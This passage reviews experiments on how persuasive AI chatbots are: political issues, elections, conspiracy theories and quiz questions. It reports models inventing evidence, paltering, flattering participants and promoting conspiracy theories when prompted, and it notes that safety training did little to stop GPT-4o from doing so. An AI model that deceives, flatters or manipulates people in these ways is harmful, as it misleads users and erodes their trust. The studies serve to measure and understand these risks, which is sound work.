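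The accuracy figures are also uncertain. The automatic checker was compared with professional fact-checkers on only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 GPT-4o and none from the models that made the most claims and the most errors. The checker might also give an obscure but true claim a low score because it couldn't find a source. The August 2024 GPT-4o, without extra training, scored 80% in the second experiment and 89% in the third, although both used the same list of issues. Differences between models within one experiment are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

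To estimate how persuasive these methods could be when combined, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, prompt, personalization and training would persuade best, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved people's opinions by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the stance, the averages were 26.1 and 15.2 points. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in the selected conversations, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is roughly 7 false claims per conversation instead of 1, and 16 true ones instead of 5.

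### Do the false claims do any of the persuading?

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested whether a model persuades better when it says more false things. They gave some copies of Llama 3.1 405B, the larger of the two Llama models, the ordinary information prompt. They gave others a deceptive prompt to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. Across about 3,600 conversations, the deceptive prompt lowered accuracy by 2.51 percentage points and did not increase persuasion. The deceptive model's persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157).

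This is decent evidence about the instruction's effect. The margin of error runs from 1.74 points worse to 0.28 points better, so for this model, permission to lie helped it persuade very little at best. But it is a very weak test of whether false claims persuade, because the deceptive model hardly lied more than the other one. Models with the information prompt made about nine claims per conversation in this experiment, and 2.51% of nine is about 0.23, so the deceptive prompt produced roughly one additional false claim in every four conversations.

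Suppose a false claim were a whole point more persuasive than a true one, which is more than three times what an average claim seems to be worth. The deceptive prompt should then have added about 0.23 points, and an experiment with a margin of error of one point either way would almost certainly have missed that. The deceptive prompt also left out the advice about citing studies, correcting misconceptions and using analogies, and this omission could have hidden a small benefit from lying.

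A second analysis uses the larger differences in accuracy that arose across all the models, prompts and training methods. For each set of conversations, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

Every claim is either accurate or inaccurate, so this is the same as:

persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × (accurate claims) + (*b* + *c*) × (inaccurate claims)

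An accurate claim adds *b* and an inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*, so *c* should be positive if inaccurate claims persuade better. It was negative in all four sets of conversations, and significantly so in two.

| Conversations | Points per accurate claim (*b*) | Points per inaccurate claim (*b* + *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first round | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| First experiment, second round | +0.43 | +0.23 |
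| Second experiment | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | +0.01 |

The estimates probably exaggerate how much more persuasive true claims are than false ones. In the third experiment, they imply that true claims did nearly all the persuading and false ones almost none, which would be good news for honesty. But the first row includes some tiny models that got about half of their claims wrong and presumably argued badly in other ways too. It isn't plausible that each false claim reduced their persuasiveness by more than two points. Their errors were more likely a sign that they were weak models overall. Similarly, Grok-3 made the most false claims in the third experiment and persuaded less than GPT-4.5, but the errors may not be the reason.

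So the equation makes it hard to believe that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, though it doesn't prove that they are less persuasive. If falsehoods explained why these models were persuasive, conditions with more false claims should have persuaded more than others with the same total number of claims, and they didn't.

The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment in which people had changed their minds more than expected. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points, while persuasion barely changed (+0.26, p = .230). The models may have become more accurate because most of the conversations they imitated probably came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than Llama. At around five claims per conversation, though, a 4.9-point gain removes only about a quarter of a false claim, so this comparison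 has the same weakness as the one with the deceptive prompt. It shows that a model can become somewhat more accurate without becoming noticeably less persuasive, but not what would happen if someone removed all ten false claims from a conversation with the March 2025 GPT-4o.

A better experiment would fix the number of claims and vary only their accuracy. The same model could argue for the same stance with 25 claims, all true in one version and 10 false in the other. A shorter version with only the 15 true claims would show whether the false ones make the argument more persuasive.

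For now, the most likely explanation is that errors are a byproduct of making many claims. But a model trained purely to persuade could still make many false claims, even if they don't help it persuade. If participants can't tell true claims from false ones, errors don't make its arguments less persuasive, so whoever trains it has no reason to remove them.

### Errors in conversations about candidates

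A second large study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), found a similar pattern in elections. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

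These models also persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence, and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. *Political Persuasion by Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on both studies, reports some of the best evidence that the facts mattered. A model became substantially less persuasive when its prompt told it not to use any factual claims. This comes closer to testing information density than comparing eight styles of argument does, although a model that can't mention any facts may also sound evasive. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the effects were larger when the conversation was about a candidate's policies than when it was about personality. This also suggests that facts mattered, since there are usually more facts to cite about a policy than about someone's character.

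In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing ones, even though they had been instructed to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), take this to mean that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". If a model has learned fewer accurate arguments for one candidate than for the other, it will run short of them sooner, and AISI's explanation would then predict more errors when it argues for that candidate.

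The gap in accuracy doesn't show whether the errors helped persuade voters. The two sides defended different candidates and had different voters to win over, so a difference in their success could have many causes. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that neither study claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive, only that inaccuracy and persuasiveness tend to increase together. The elections do provide a clear case of inaccuracy without any instruction to deceive. Requiring a model to be honest won't remove errors that come from gaps in its knowledge.

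### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

All the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study came out by early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on somewhat newer models, and the prompt no longer had an overall advantage.

Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 participants and four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The models argued either that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, or that the United States should not raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour. Half had the information prompt, and the rest had a plain instruction to persuade. The researchers compared the share of people who took the model's side with the share in a group that had no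 persuasive conversation. On tuition, the share was 19.6 percentage points higher with the information prompt and 21.0 points higher with the plain one. On the minimum wage, it was 13.9 and 13.3 points higher.

| Model | Information prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Grok 4 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 17.1 |

The differences for the first three models are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference for GPT-4.1 is not. Telling it to rely on facts made it less persuasive. In November 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They concluded from both experiments that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less persuasive.

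This doesn't refute the idea that information persuades. Newer models may already use plenty of facts when told only to be persuasive, so an instruction to use facts adds little. Consistent with this, the March 2025 GPT-4o in the earlier data made about three times as many claims as the August 2024 version even without the information prompt. GPT-4.1 may also have used so many facts that it bored or overwhelmed people. The experiment covered only two issues, both in the United States, which may not be typical of the 707 that Hackenburg and colleagues used. But it does show that a prompt's effect on one generation of models doesn't reliably predict its effect on the next.

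The link between persuasion and inaccuracy could also change. If models make errors because they run out of facts, a model that knows more, or that can search the web while it argues, should be able to make 30 claims with few mistakes. If the errors persist in such a model, the more likely cause is training that rewards persuasion but not accuracy.

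## Can a model raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as it lowers it?

If models change minds mainly by supplying facts, true conclusions should have an advantage, since they usually have more facts behind them. Conspiracy theories are a good test of this because investigators and journalists have spent decades collecting evidence against the famous ones, and a model can draw on all of it. Early experiments were encouraging, but the models in them argued only against the theories. When researchers had one model argue for and against them without telling it to stick to the truth, it was about equally persuasive on both sides. That changed when they added the instruction.

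### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked almost 2,200 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Belief also fell, though by less, among people who considered the theory central to their worldview, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims true and the other 0.8% misleading, according to NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*.

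Many psychologists had expected facts to fail, because they thought people believe conspiracy theories for emotional or social reasons. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The standard conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points, from an average of about 80. It worked about as well when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, called the exchange a debate, or halved the length of the replies. But when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect fell to 3.8 points. The model instead used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11.

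In the second experiment, GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for an unrelated chat. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about four-fifths of the full conversation's effect. The prompt that weakened the effect ruled out both facts and reasoning, so the experiments can't separate the two. The first experiment could have missed changes that reduced the effect by less than about half, so a friendly tone or a neutral image may still help a little.

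A model needs facts to argue against a conspiracy theory, and a new theory may appear before many facts are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report experiments they ran within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Arguing with a model lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with an unrelated chat. A fixed list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point, so a model's ability to respond to each person's reasons seems to matter.

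Almost nobody knew anything about the Trump gunman's motives at the time of those conversations. The model relied less on facts and logic than it did with older theories, and more on urging caution and asking people to reflect. The effect was smaller than the 11 to 15 points in *Just the Facts*, as one would expect if the true side persuades better when more evidence exists. But the studies also differed in other ways, including participants' initial beliefs.

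### The same model on both sides

In January 2026, Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others reported three studies with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for both believing and doubting it. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the rest. In most conversations, participants sent four or five messages over about five minutes. The consent form included a warning that some of the information might be inaccurate.

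The first study used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to refuse as few requests as possible. The model was prompted to make the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert and invent evidence if that would help. The prompts for the two sides differed only in the conclusion to argue for. This avoids the main problem with Danry and colleagues' headline experiment, where only the deceptive AI argued for wrong answers.

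The model raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. That is a truth advantage of −1.6 points, which is not significantly different from zero. A similar comparison in the third study had a margin of error of about ±3 points, and the margin here is probably close to that. If so, the false side could be ahead by a few points, but a truth advantage of more than a point or two is unlikely.

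The average shifts were similar, but 16% of participants shifted by a very large amount when the model argued against the theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it. Arguing against the theory must therefore have moved many of the other participants less. Perhaps a few people heard a fact that settled the question for them, which is more likely to happen when the conclusion is true. Starting positions may also have contributed. Someone who begins at 70 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, so if more participants began above the midpoint than below it, large falls would be more common than large rises.

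Participants rated the model's arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger, more informative and more collaborative than its arguments against it. Their trust in AI also rose more when the model argued for the theory. One possible reason is that people had already heard the official account, so the case against it gave them more new information.

In the second study, the researchers used the standard GPT-4o with its usual safeguards and got similar results. OpenAI's safety training did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories on request.

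This may still fit the finding that facts drive these conversations. Costello and colleagues suggest that people respond to claims that look like facts because they can't check them mid-conversation. The claims supporting the theories were less accurate, but in the first study only 26.5% of the checkable ones scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 11.8% of those opposing a theory.

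### Telling the model to use only the truth

In the third study, the researchers used the standard GPT-4o again but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. They instructed it to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was arguing for.

| Instruction | Effect of arguing for the theory | Effect of arguing against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence (first study) | 13.7 | 12.1 | −1.6 |
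| Accurate arguments only (third study) | 4.83 | 11.2 | +6.4 |

The truth-only prompt barely reduced the true side's persuasive effect but cut the false side's by more than half. This fits the theoretical argument that permission to lie should mainly help the side with fewer good facts. The prompt also adds a case missing from the headline experiment, in which a model is told to be honest while arguing for the wrong conclusion.

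Part of the reduction came from the model failing to argue for the theory at all. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to do so. Often the model began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. If *x* is the average effect in the conversations where the model did as it was told, then

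0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.83

which gives *x* ≈ 8.2 points. So even when the model made the case, it was less persuasive. Costello and colleagues report that its effect in these conversations was 64% of what the standard model had achieved when it could invent evidence, which implies about 12.8 points in the second study. Going from 12.8 to 8.2 is a loss of 4.6 points from weaker arguments, and going from 8.2 to 4.8 is a loss of 3.4 points from the model not doing what it was told. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to the model switching sides, but by this calculation weaker arguments account for slightly more than half.

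The split is approximate, because the model may have refused to argue for the theories with the least evidence, leaving easier cases among the rest. The researchers therefore compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for the theory if asked. Among these, arguing against the theory was still more persuasive by 3.1 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 6.1. This is modest evidence that truth has an advantage when both persuaders are honest. The split also depends on an automated judge, which decided from the model's first substantial reply whether it had complied. Such judgements agree with human ones 84% of the time.

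Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can get around a refusal by trying another model or rewording the request, and has no reason to tell the model to be truthful. The prompt is therefore useful mainly to developers, who could train the same restriction into a model so that whoever writes its instructions can't easily remove it.

Permission to make up evidence didn't make the model more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiment, perhaps because the model barely used it. The topics may also explain the difference. Either side of a debate about the minimum wage can make plenty of true points, but far fewer support the claim that the US government planned 9/11, so a model that can't make up evidence will run short of arguments for it.

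### Misleading with true statements

The truth-only model still raised belief by almost 5 points. Some of this increase came from errors, but much of it probably came from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A letting agent palters, for example, by telling a tenant only true things about a damp flat and leaving out the damp.

A model trying to convince someone that NASA faked the Moon landings could say that the flag seems to ripple in some of the footage, that NASA appears to have recorded over its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, and that the US government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. All of this is true, so someone who checked each claim would find no errors. But the model would have left out that a rod along the top held the flag out and that broadcasters kept copies of the footage.

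Costello and colleagues examined the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations in each study. Belief still rose in these conversations, by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. In the first two studies, the rise was not far below the effect across all conversations, which suggests that the model didn't depend on telling many lies.

The researchers didn't assign accuracy at random, which weakens the analysis. The most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them, which would be easier to defend honestly. A few false claims can also make an otherwise accurate argument persuasive. Still, a filter that removes false sentences seems unlikely to have stopped most of this persuasion.

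Paltering works well, but the truth-only prompt still helped. One reason may be that true statements can mislead only when some of them are suggestive, and a theory about a real cover-up offers more of those than a theory about lizards ruling the world. The prompt also told the model to aim for truthful arguments, not just true sentences, and a model that followed this instruction closely would have had trouble defending a false conclusion.

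### Undoing the damage

After each conversation in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers corrected what it had said. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or made-up information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript, including the first model's instructions, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim.

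This left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start of the experiment. The result is reassuring because it suggests that people who have just accepted a false claim don't necessarily cling to it.

But these were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, everyone received it, and it could address what the first model had said and why. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never find out, and anyone trying to help them will usually have to guess what it told them. The correction was also a second persuasive conversation. Arguing against a theory lowers belief by about 12 points anyway, so the correction might have undone most of the increase without exposing any particular lie.

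In a later study, the researchers also gave corrections to people whose model had argued against the theory, and these people's belief stayed down. So correcting false claims didn't simply reverse the first model's effect, whether that model had raised or lowered belief. But the same GPT-4o made the corrections in both cases, and it may have been biased against conspiracy theories throughout.

### How well do conspiracy theories stand in for falsehoods?

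The researchers treated arguing for a conspiracy theory as arguing for a false conclusion. This is usually right, but participants chose their own theories, and these included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute. If a fraction *p* of the theories are true, then the model that argues for them is on the right side in those cases, and the experiment measures

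measured truth advantage = (1 − 2*p*) × actual truth advantage

assuming that the actual advantage is the same for every theory. If one theory in ten were true, an actual advantage of 5 points would appear as 4. Mislabelled theories could therefore hide part of a truth advantage, but they would have to be very common to hide most of it.

Another possible source of error is that thinking about the theory may itself have changed participants' beliefs, and the studies had no group that talked about something unrelated. Suppose it made participants one point more sceptical, whichever side the model argued. Arguing against the theory would then look one point more effective than it was, and arguing for it one point less, so the truth advantage would look two points larger than it is. If thinking about the theory instead made people believe it more, the advantage would look smaller than it is.

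All the participants were undecided, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves open whether a model could convince someone who firmly rejects a theory. Researchers have better evidence about firm believers, whose average belief started above 80 in *Just the Facts* and still fell.

The evidence for the truth-only prompt's effect also comes from comparing studies that recruited different people. Participants averaged 59 years old in the first two studies and 48 in the third. The younger group might have been harder to convince of conspiracy theories, but they responded to arguments against the theories about as much as the older groups did. The researchers now label the third study exploratory, because they reused the second study's plan without registering it separately.

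Finally, language models did nearly all the fact-checking. If their web searches found more pages debunking a theory than supporting it, the pro-conspiracy arguments may look less accurate than they were. This wouldn't affect the changes in belief, which come from participants' own ratings.

### What newer models do

FAR.AI still lists the paper as a preprint. Jones and colleagues, who used questions with known answers, also found only limited evidence of a truth advantage. Costello and colleagues have since added a fourth study, with 1,272 participants and four newer models. This addresses the objection that their results might apply only to GPT-4o. As in the first two studies, the prompts allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the four models usually followed their instructions.

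| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Effect of arguing for | Effect of arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

The truth advantage averages almost zero across the three models, but they differ. Claude raised belief by 6.1 points more than it lowered it, while Gemini lowered belief by 9.2 points more than it raised it. Judging by the published margins of error, chance would not easily explain either gap. Some of Gemini's gap comes from the 12% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory. The average symmetry may therefore depend partly on which models the researchers chose, and not be a stable fact about how people respond to arguments.

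Claude also made the smallest share of false claims of the three models, yet it raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models persuade better when they lie more.

Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 argued for a conspiracy theory only 21% of the time when told to. In most conversations it argued against the theory instead, and participants' belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The prompt hadn't asked for honesty, so this behavior must have come from how OpenAI built the model.

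The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for the theory, the proportion willing to post in favour of it rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That caution would counteract the appeal of novelty, which some researchers think helps false news spread. Nobody posted anything during the study, so the results show only what people said they would share.

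Pooling all four studies, the researchers found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. After excluding conversations in which the model hadn't argued its assigned side, they also found that participants rated the model slightly higher when it argued against the theory. In January they had reported the opposite, and they don't explain the reversal, so the earlier finding that people prefer the pro-conspiracy model is doubtful.

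*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models will argue for conspiracy theories when asked, but not whether they convince anyone. Researchers asked models to persuade people of statements ranging from the harmless to the criminal, and a second model marked whether each message made any attempt to persuade, however weak. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried when the topic was a conspiracy theory.

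In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test for FAR.AI in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15 to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI, up from about zero for the earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those on far more harmful topics.

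These refusal rates don't reliably predict how often the next model will refuse. GPT-5.2 declined to promote conspiracy theories far more often in Costello and colleagues' study than GPT-5.1 did in FAR.AI's test, while Claude Opus 4.6 declined less often than Opus 4.5. The two tests used different prompts and different theories, so some of the change may come from the tests rather than the models.

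Both tests used models instructed to persuade. Chatbots asked ordinary questions are less likely to promote falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. So a person who asks a chatbot about a false rumour will usually hear the case against it, unless whoever set up the chatbot has told it to argue for the rumour.

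## Does arguing for the right answer help when a right answer exists?

In experiments using quiz questions with settled answers, models persuade unsure people of wrong answers about as well as right ones. Models are better at persuading people of right answers than wrong ones when those people start out confident, and the difference is much larger when people can check the evidence or hear someone argue the other side.

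### Paid persuaders and paid quiz takers

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They paid quiz takers for correct answers, and paid human partners when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 replaced Claude, and questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts.

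Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Most of that gap comes from people who would have answered correctly anyway, so the table compares each group with people who worked alone.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when persuader argued for right answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for wrong answer | Truth advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
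| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | −2.9 |
| Human persuaders | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | −9.2 |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Each model's truth advantage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so Claude's could easily be due to chance, but DeepSeek's probably isn't.

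But both models had more room to lower accuracy than to raise it. Out of 100 people, about 30 would have got a typical question wrong alone, and Claude corrected 12 of them, or 41%. The other 70 would have been right, and Claude misled 15 of them, or 22%. DeepSeek corrected 34% and misled 23%. By this measure, both models were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. The measure may overstate that advantage, because people who get a question wrong are often guessing, and it's easy to talk someone out of a guess. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using questions that about half of people get right.

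The truth advantage in points has a practical meaning here, because the persuaders argued for each side about half the time:

truth advantage = 2 × (average accuracy with the persuader − accuracy alone)

Average accuracy was slightly lower with Claude (about 68.8%) than without it (70.2%). So consulting an adviser that is right half the time makes people better informed only if the truth advantage is positive.

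Claude's style may partly explain why it was so good at persuading people of both right and wrong answers. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and it more often used words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Liu and colleagues estimate that these words account for about 1.5 of the 7.6 points by which Claude outdid human persuaders overall. This is only a correlation, but a persuader can easily sound confident whether or not the answer is right.

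### Signs of growing resistance

The models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude's success when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points between the first and the tenth. Its success when arguing for right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek's results were similar, at 1.3 and 0.4 points. Human persuaders didn't become less persuasive, whether they argued for right or wrong answers.

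If people gradually learn to resist a model's wrong answers but not its right ones, right answers would gain an advantage that a single conversation can't reveal. However, a statistically significant decline in persuasion for one kind of answer and a non-significant decline for the other don't prove that the two declines differ.

Some quiz takers seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where Claude argued for the wrong answer and the person remained at least 80% confident in the right one. After such a case, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Part of this drop could be because people who hold firm once are likely to do so again. But that should also apply to people talking with human persuaders, and their rate barely changed.

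### Unsure people follow either side

Jones and colleagues used questions that people get right only about half the time. One asks what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and drops it into the pool. (It falls, because the floating rock displaced its own weight in water and the sunken rock displaces only its volume.)

Participants answered 30 such questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the researchers varied the adviser's track record by having it argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so it defended the right answer to people who had been wrong and the wrong answer to people who had been right. Because everyone started out disagreeing with the adviser, its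 success rates in the two groups are directly comparable.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked with GPT-4.5. For the fifth discussion, the researchers chose questions that participants were unsure about, with an average confidence of 21 out of 100. They had planned in advance to test whether the model would persuade better when it was right. It persuaded participants 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few people, the true difference could range from an 8-point advantage for right answers to a 20-point advantage for wrong ones. A second experiment, with 128 students, also found no advantage for right answers in the fifth discussion.

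The result was different for the first question. In the second experiment, the model persuaded 88% of people when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. Participants had felt very sure of their answers to the first four questions, which suggested that confidence might matter. But in the third experiment, the difference on the first question was small among people who discussed it without feedback. The model persuaded 65% of them when it was right and 59% when it was wrong.

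To get a clearer answer, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the model disagreed with the participant and its track record had no bearing on which side it argued. The model succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. Confidence made a large difference:

| Participant's starting confidence | Success arguing for right answer | Success arguing for wrong answer | Truth advantage |
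|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

These figures are estimates from a fitted curve, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so the 17-point figure in particular could be fairly inaccurate.

Confidence helped people resist the model when they were right, but much less when they were wrong. Perhaps people who are sure of a right answer often have a reason that stands up to argument, while people who are sure of a wrong one often rely on an intuition that a good explanation can overturn.

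People can't use their own confidence to tell which group they are in. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Only about a fifth of all answers were that confident, and people probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, where the truth advantage was close to zero. The conspiracy experiments that found persuasive symmetry also recruited only undecided people.

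People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and more accurate, but they were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

### What conversation adds

A right answer might persuade better just because it sounds more plausible. To check this, the third experiment gave some participants a hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", but no argument. The table shows how often participants who received no feedback switched to the adviser's answer in the first four rounds.

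| Type of advice | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Hint only | 25% | 32% |

Right answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones when given as bare hints, but they were much more persuasive in conversation. Some of the gap in conversation could come from trust that built up over the rounds, because some participants had an adviser that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. But without feedback, an adviser's record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was in the fifth round, so the arguments themselves probably account for most of the gap.

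Jones and colleagues used a model to label transcripts of 3,563 conversations from all four experiments. The labels suggest that models used more mathematics and more appeals to general principles when they argued for the right answer. They made a false statement in 7% of those conversations, compared with 94% when they argued for the wrong answer. Someone who knows a little about the subject might catch these errors, but someone who knows nothing may find both arguments equally convincing.

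Some wrong answers were too hard for the models to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the question is when it was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the models had to argue for day 5, they gave up in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, they abandoned a wrong answer 8% of the time, but a right one only once in 1,467 conversations.

Without the few such cases among the 677 combined conversations, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remains. GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough puzzle and other troublesome questions by then, but GPT-5 may also be better at following instructions. If so, people will less often see newer models give up on a false argument.

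After accounting for overlaps between tactics, the researchers found that only flattery and misleading statements were linked to success, while outright false statements were not. A model that flattered the participant in its first message was especially likely to win them over. The finding about misleading statements is shaky, because human raters often disagreed about what counts as one. Models also rarely relied on paltering here, perhaps because the prompt allowed them to lie. Only 1.4% of conversations contained a misleading statement without a false one.

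### Learning whom to distrust

Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion and others didn't, and this difference was crucial. The table shows how often the model persuaded participants in the fifth discussion, depending on its record in the first four.

| Participants | Feedback | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
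| Unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

People trusted the unreliable model much less when they received feedback. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

In the second experiment, participants without feedback still rated the always-right model as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one. They also resisted the wrong answers more often in the early discussions, but they didn't carry that resistance over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

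This seems to conflict with the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where people became more resistant to wrong answers as they went along. The results may differ because the quiz takers had money at stake and twice as many questions, and they knew more of the answers to begin with, so they had more chances to catch their partner in an error.

Feedback also has limits, since unsure participants who had just learned that the model was wrong four times in a row still followed it 61% of the time. They couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose, and rated the two as about equally likely. A good record can also mislead people. In the first experiment, a model that had been right four times then argued for a wrong answer with 24 people, and 23 accepted it.

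People also didn't need to see a good record before they trusted a model. On the first question of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Trust mostly started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors.

### Is it the truth, or what the model would say anyway?

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders and gave everyone feedback. This time, participants were about 90% confident in their first answers to the final question. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively.

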